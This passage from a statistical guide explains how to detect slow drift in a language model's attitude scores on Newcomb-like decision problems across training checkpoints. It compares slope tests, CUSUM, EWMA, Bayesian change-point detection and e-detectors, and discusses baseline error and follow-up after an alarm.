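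Neighbouring checkpoints in slow erosion belong to that second group, so early stopping would save almost nothing. An equivalence margin of 2 points helped with close pairs, because the test could stop once the gap was clearly smaller than that. Arviv and colleagues also report that their method separated 76% of pairs, against 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, though their method could use up to 12 times as many questions.

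Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, used Wald's sequential test to check whether AI agents got worse after an update. He estimates that detecting a 10-point drop with a fixed number of runs takes about 100 runs per scenario, or $25,000 to $75,000 for 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 per run. He reports that Wald's test cut the number of runs by 78%. For the error rates he gives, theory predicts a saving of 45% when the drop is exactly the size the test was designed to detect and 53% when there is no drop. The agents he tested probably either declined by much more than 10 points or improved, so the saving is likely to be smaller for subtle shifts.

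*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tests optstop, a tool published by the UK AI Security Institute, on evaluations of about 200 items with ten answers each. The tool stops sampling when a 97% interval for the score is narrower than 5 points or has almost stopped shrinking. In nine settings, it cut the number of planned answers by 57% to 97%. The reduction was smallest for scores in the middle of the range, such as the running example's.

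The stopping rule aims for precision and does not guarantee a false-alarm rate across a series of checkpoints. Scores from the shortened runs differed from full-run scores by 0.6 points on average, slightly more than the running example's drift between neighbouring checkpoints. The interval also describes items in general rather than the fixed set, so with 130 evenly spread items it could never become narrower than about 11 points, and sampling would end only because the interval had stopped shrinking. Finally, optstop samples more cautiously when a score is below 1%, to avoid missing a rare success, but not when it is above 99%. For an attitude score, a model's first few departures from an answer it has always given matter just as much near 100% as near 0%.

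## Detecting gradual trends and change points

A test between neighbouring checkpoints has little power to detect slow erosion. In the running example, it detects the half-point loss about 6% of the time, barely more than its 5% false-alarm rate. Twenty such tests would produce 1.2 alarms on average for the eroding model and 1.0 for an unchanged one.

The full set of scores contains much stronger evidence because the losses add up to 10 points. Trend tests and change-point methods use this evidence by combining scores from many checkpoints. A change point is the moment when the process generating the scores changes.

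### Fitting a line through all the scores

Number the checkpoints from 0 (the baseline) to 20 and let x(t) be the score at checkpoint t. The least-squares slope is

slope = Σ (t − 10) × x(t) / 770

where 770 is the sum of (t − 10)² over the 21 checkpoints. Answer noise alone gives each score a standard error of 1.13 points, so the slope's standard error is 1.13/√770 = 0.041 points per checkpoint. The smallest detectable slope is 2.8 times that, or about 0.11 points per checkpoint, which amounts to 2.3 points over the run. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can detect a fall of 4.5 points, so the 19 checkpoints in between halve the minimum detectable effect.

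A single planned slope test would have 80% power by checkpoint 7 in the running example, two checkpoints earlier than a comparison with the baseline. An evaluator who refits the line at every checkpoint would need to correct for repeated testing.

If the model's true score also fluctuates by 2 points from one checkpoint to the next, independently each time, the scatter of the scores rises from 1.13 points to 2.3, and the smallest detectable slope rises to about 0.23 points per checkpoint. Testing more checkpoints reduces the effect of this fluctuation on the estimated slope, but sampling more answers per checkpoint does not. The evaluator won't know the size of the fluctuation in advance, so it is safer to estimate the scatter from the distances between the scores and the fitted line. With 21 scores, this raises the smallest detectable slope by about 5%.

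Slope tests are less reliable for sudden changes. They can detect a sudden fall halfway through the run if it is at least 1.6 points, but a fall that affects only the last checkpoint must be at least 8.8 points. These figures apply to the 130 fixed items. To make a claim about Newcomb-like problems in general, the evaluator can fit a line to each item and calculate the standard error from the spread of the 130 slopes.

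### Why a random walk can look like a trend

If the fluctuations don't fade, the score follows a random walk, in which each checkpoint's score is the previous score plus a random change. Each score then includes all the earlier changes, so 21 scores carry much less information about the slope than 21 independent ones would. A few early changes in the same direction also shift every later score, which can look like a trend.

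The random steps of 0.67 points per interval considered earlier give a standard deviation of 3 points after 20 intervals. Even if the steps are unbiased, the slope of the fitted line will typically be about 0.16 points per checkpoint, four times the standard error from answer noise. A test that allows only for answer noise would report a trend in about 63% of such runs. A test that instead estimates noise from the scatter around the fitted line would still find a significant trend in roughly half of them.

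These results correctly show that this model has changed, because its true score has moved, but they are misleading about what will happen next. Extending a line that fell 5 points over 20 checkpoints predicts another 5-point fall over the next 20, but the best forecast for a random walk is no further change. A developer who altered the training data to stop such a "trend" would probably see it stop, and might wrongly credit the new data.

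A steady drift needs a slope of about 0.46 points per checkpoint, or 9.3 points over the run, to be distinguishable from a random walk of this size. A single run needs nearly the same change, 9.5 points, to show that its recipe causes erosion, and for the same reason. Even with unlimited answers, the drift would still need to total 9.0 points over the run.

### The cumulative sum

The slope test suits an analysis after training. For an alarm during training, the classic tool is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and factories adopted for quality control. To watch for a fall in the attitude score, the evaluator calculates

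C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + y(t) − k), starting from C(0) = 0

- y(t) is how far the score at checkpoint t lies below the baseline, in standard errors.
- k is the allowance, a small amount subtracted each time so that noise doesn't build up. The usual choice is half the shift that the evaluator wants to detect quickly.
- h is the threshold. The evaluator raises an alarm when C(t) exceeds it.

A second sum, with the sign of y(t) reversed, detects rises. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the sum from becoming negative during a long quiet period, which would delay detection of a later fall.

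The table runs the calculation on the running example's true scores, without noise, using an allowance of 0.5.

| Checkpoint | Score | Fall in standard errors, y(t) | C(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 48.5 | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 48.0 | 1.77 | 2.47 |
| 5 | 47.5 | 2.21 | 4.18 |
| 6 | 47.0 | 2.65 | 6.33 |

The alarm comes at checkpoint 5 with a threshold of 4 and at checkpoint 6 with a threshold of 5. Noise makes the timing vary, but with a threshold of 5 and a perfectly known baseline, the chance of an alarm by checkpoint 7 is at least 93%.

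The average run length of such a rule is the average number of checkpoints until it raises an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. The software company SAS publishes run lengths for many combinations of allowance and threshold. The next table gives some of them for an allowance of 0.5 and a rule that detects shifts in both directions, with the shifts converted to the running example's points.

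| Constant shift from the baseline | Average run length, threshold 4 | Average run length, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 168 | 465 |
| 0.28 points (0.25 standard errors) | 74 | 139 |
| 0.57 points (0.5) | 27 | 38 |
| 1.13 points (1) | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2.26 points (2) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Watching only for falls doubles the average run length for an unchanged model, to 335 checkpoints at a threshold of 4 and 931 at a threshold of 5. Watching for both rises and falls at a threshold of 5 gives an average run length of 465, but an unchanged model would still trigger a false alarm within 20 checkpoints roughly 3% of the time. At a threshold of 4, it would do so roughly 9% of the time.

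Those rates hold only if the standard error is right. If the score fluctuates by 2 points between checkpoints and the evaluator's standard error includes only answer noise, the nominal threshold of 5 is effectively about 2.5 and the allowance about 0.25. With those values, the published average run length before a false alarm is under 14 checkpoints.

### How a poor baseline distorts every later alarm

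The CUSUM adds up differences from the baseline, so it adds any error in the baseline again at each checkpoint. In the running example, the evaluator measures the baseline once, with ten answers per item, so it has the same standard error as any other score, 1.13 points. If the baseline comes out 1.13 points too high, every later checkpoint appears to have fallen by that amount, and an unchanged model triggers an alarm after about 10 checkpoints on average instead of 465 (see the table above).

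A baseline error at least this large, in either direction, occurs 32% of the time. By a rough calculation that averages over all possible errors, more than half of unchanged models would trigger a false alarm within 20 checkpoints. A baseline that is 1.13 points too low instead delays the alarm for a falling score, to checkpoint 8 in the noise-free example.

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated a CUSUM designed to have an average run length of 100. Even when they estimated the baseline from 1,000 past observations, the true average run length varied substantially from one baseline to another. Here, one observation is a round of ten answers per item, so 1,000 observations would require 1.3 million answers.

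Adjusting the threshold so that the run length is right on average still leaves some baselines with many early false alarms, because lucky baselines produce extremely long runs that raise the average. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) makes the same point about factory charts. Gandy and Kvaløy instead resample the baseline data to find a threshold that guarantees the intended run length for, say, 90% of baselines. They report that this slows detection only modestly.

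The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through a similar correction for a related chart with 100 baseline observations, which raises the alarm limit from 2.94 to 3.38 standard errors. With one baseline observation, as in the running example, the correction would have to be enormous.

One practical remedy is to collect 100 baseline answers per item, which reduces the typical baseline error to about 0.3 standard errors, at which the average run length is around 100. The other is to collect fresh baseline answers at every checkpoint, as the betting test required, so that the errors tend to cancel. If half of each checkpoint's answers go to the baseline, the false-alarm rate is reliable, but the noise-free alarm comes at checkpoint 8 or 9 instead of 5 or 6.

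### Moving averages, run-length probabilities and e-detectors

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives the newest score the most weight and lets older ones fade:

z(t) = λ × x(t) + (1 − λ) × z(t − 1), starting from the baseline

With λ = 0.2, a score's weight shrinks by a fifth at each later checkpoint. The evaluator raises an alarm when z(t) strays too far from the baseline. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares an EWMA with a CUSUM that has the same false-alarm rate. After a sudden shift of one standard error, both take about 10.4 checkpoints on average to raise an alarm. Judging each score alone, with a limit of three standard errors, takes 44 checkpoints. For shifts of three standard errors or more, judging each score alone is slightly faster.

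Quality-control researchers have proposed many elaborations of both charts. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) retested several that add extra alarm rules and found no convincing reason to prefer them to the plain versions.

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that updates the probability of every possible run length, or time since the last change, after each score. At each step, the run length either grows by one or resets to zero. The evaluator must specify the probability of a change at each step and the range of levels the score might move to.

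Suppose the evaluator puts the chance of a change at 1 in 20 per checkpoint and expects any new level to lie around 50, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the first 11 scores averaged 50 and the level is known not to have changed so far, a score of 47 raises the probability of a change to about 20%. A second 47 raises it to about 75%, because that score fits the new level much better than the old one. If the evaluator had put the chance of a change at 1 in 200, the same two scores would raise the probability to only about 23%. The method's false-alarm rate therefore depends on the prior. The method also assumes a constant level between abrupt changes, which doesn't describe slow erosion.

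E-detectors aim for a guarantee with weaker assumptions. They extend the betting approach to repeated testing, whose weakness was that a long quiet period shrinks the stake. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new bet at every step. In one version, M is the total value of all the bets and L(t) is the multiplier from checkpoint t's data:

M(t) = L(t) × (M(t − 1) + 1)

The bettor puts in one unit at each checkpoint, so for an unchanged model, the expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected number of checkpoints. If the evaluator stops when the total M reaches 465, the expected number of checkpoints until a false alarm is therefore at least 465. The proof doesn't require normal scores or independent checkpoints, but the multiplier must average at most 1 given everything seen so far, which, as before, requires fresh baseline answers at each checkpoint. The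 same argument limits the chance of a false alarm within 20 checkpoints to 20/465, or 4.3%.

Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on eight seasons of basketball results, where scores are hard to model and the team's average keeps changing. With the average run length set to at least 1,000 games, the detector picked up the Cleveland Cavaliers' improvement during the season in which LeBron James returned. Unlike the bound on false alarms, their bounds on detection delay assume that the data after a change are independent of the data before it. As with e-processes, the evaluator can average several detectors that bet on shifts of different sizes (*Sequential change-point detection*, 2022).

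The table compares the methods on noise-free scores for the 130 items. The CUSUM, the EWMA and the e-detector use half of each checkpoint's answers for a fresh baseline, and the e-detector bets equally on a 2.5-point fall and a 2.5-point rise. The Bayesian method uses all the answers on the current checkpoint, with earlier scores as the reference, and raises an alarm when a change is more likely than not. The sudden fall comes after ten stable checkpoints.

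| Method | Main assumptions | False-alarm guarantee | Checkpoints to detect a sudden 4.5-point fall | Checkpoint of alarm, half-point drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold 5 | Independent, normal scores with known noise | Average run length of 465 if the assumptions hold | 4 | 9 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.2 | The same | The same | 4 | 8 |
| E-detector, threshold 465 | Multiplier averages at most 1 if nothing has changed | Average run length of at least 465 | 4 | 9 |
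| Bayesian run lengths | Constant level between abrupt changes, and a chosen prior | None | 1 | 8 |

The Bayesian method detects the sudden fall so quickly mainly because it compares new scores against 11 earlier ones and does not remeasure the baseline. It loses most of that advantage on the drift. The other three methods differ by at most one checkpoint, so the quality of the baseline matters more than the choice among them. Noise in real scores can move any of these alarms by several checkpoints. Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, provides software that calculates average run lengths for CUSUM and EWMA charts when the mean drifts gradually.

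### Change-point methods on language models

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) apply change-point methods to a language model's checkpoints in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*. They trained a small model on 100 million words and saved checkpoints between steps 100 and 30,800. At each checkpoint, they tested whether the model gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, using 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns. They then looked for the checkpoint at which this probability gap changed most.

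Manna and colleagues' analysis dates changes after training and does not flag them while training is under way. The dates can also depend heavily on the method. For the patterns that the model eventually got right, their two methods never picked the same checkpoint. For one verb pattern, one method picked step 30,000 and the other step 8,200.

The formula may be part of the reason. The statistic they call CUSUM is the difference between the average of all scores after a candidate point and the average of all scores before it, whereas Page's CUSUM is a running sum. The method picks the point where this difference is largest. Near either end of the series, one of the averages uses very few scores, so noise can easily make the difference large.

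The problem is worse for a steady drift. In the running example, the average after any split is 5.25 points below the average before it, so noise alone would determine the estimated date of the change. Weighting the difference by the number of scores on each side removes the bias toward splits near the ends, but it places the change near the middle of the run, around checkpoint 10, although the drift began at the baseline.

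Change-point detection has also been used on language models to monitor things other than training. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies it within a single answer, to detect the word at which a model starts making things up. A simple CUSUM detected the onset after 41 tokens, while a better per-token score detected it after 18 without accumulating evidence across tokens. For attitude scores, too, better items or less noise per answer may improve detection more than a more sophisticated alarm rule would.

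Alarm rules tuned on one model may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed rules for long dialogues on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends change-point detection for deployed models, whose users, data sources and weights all change.

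No published study appears to have run Page's recursion, a Bayesian detector or an e-detector on decision-theoretic attitudes across checkpoints, so the delays in the table above are calculated rather than observed. A developer could test them by fine-tuning copies of a model by known amounts, as Kaplan did with harmful medical advice, and running the alarm on the resulting series.

### What to do after an alarm

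The scores that triggered an alarm tend to overstate the shift, so the evaluator should measure again, ideally on fresh items in case the alarm reflects a quirk of the original 130. The retest needs more answers than the monitor did. If the alarm comes at checkpoint 6, the true loss at that point is only 3 points. Another round of ten answers per item from the baseline and from checkpoint 6 would confirm that loss less than half the time. To detect a 3-point loss with 80% power using 130 new items, and to generalize the result to similar problems, the evaluator would need about 51 answers per item from each checkpoint, or 13,260 in all, assuming the correlation of 0.95 between checkpoints used earlier.

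The evaluator should also break the score down by type of problem. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, two of seven kinds of disposition shifted clearly while the overall score didn't change. A model might similarly become less cooperative with copies of itself and more inclined to one-box, leaving the attitude score unchanged. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) treats a change point in one measure as a real transition only if another measure changes too. For attitudes, the second measure could be the model's answers with reasoning switched off. The same study removes any linear trend before looking for change points, which would delete most of the evidence of slow erosion.

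The usual CUSUM estimate of the onset is the last checkpoint at which the sum was zero. In the noise-free example that is checkpoint 1, one checkpoint too late. The standard formula for the size of the shift gives a loss of 2 points, although the model has lost 3. The formula assumes a sudden shift, so in effect it averages the loss since the estimated onset.

A broken line, flat until the onset and sloping afterwards, is a better model for gradual erosion. If a half-point drift began at checkpoint 10 and continued to checkpoint 20, fitting this line to all 21 scores would give a 95% interval for the onset of about 3.3 checkpoints either way. Because the developer has kept the checkpoints, the evaluator can collect 100 answers per item from each, which narrows the interval to about one checkpoint either way.

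The precision of the estimated onset matters when the evaluator compares the onset with events in the training log, such as a new data mix, a different learning rate or a switch from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. If the log records four such events spread evenly over the run, and the onset is uncertain by three checkpoints either way, every possible onset lies close to one of them. The evaluator should also rule out changes in the test itself, such as a different server, prompt or effort setting.

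A match in the log only suggests a cause. To test it, the developer can restart training from a checkpoint before the onset, preferably several times with the suspected change and several times without it, and compare the attitude scores of the two groups.

If the change is real and the developer accepts it, the old baseline no longer describes the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* notes that guarantees calibrated before a change may have to be suspended and rebuilt afterwards. The evaluator should then measure a new baseline as carefully as the first, and keep comparing later checkpoints with the original too, so that accepted shifts can't add up unnoticed.
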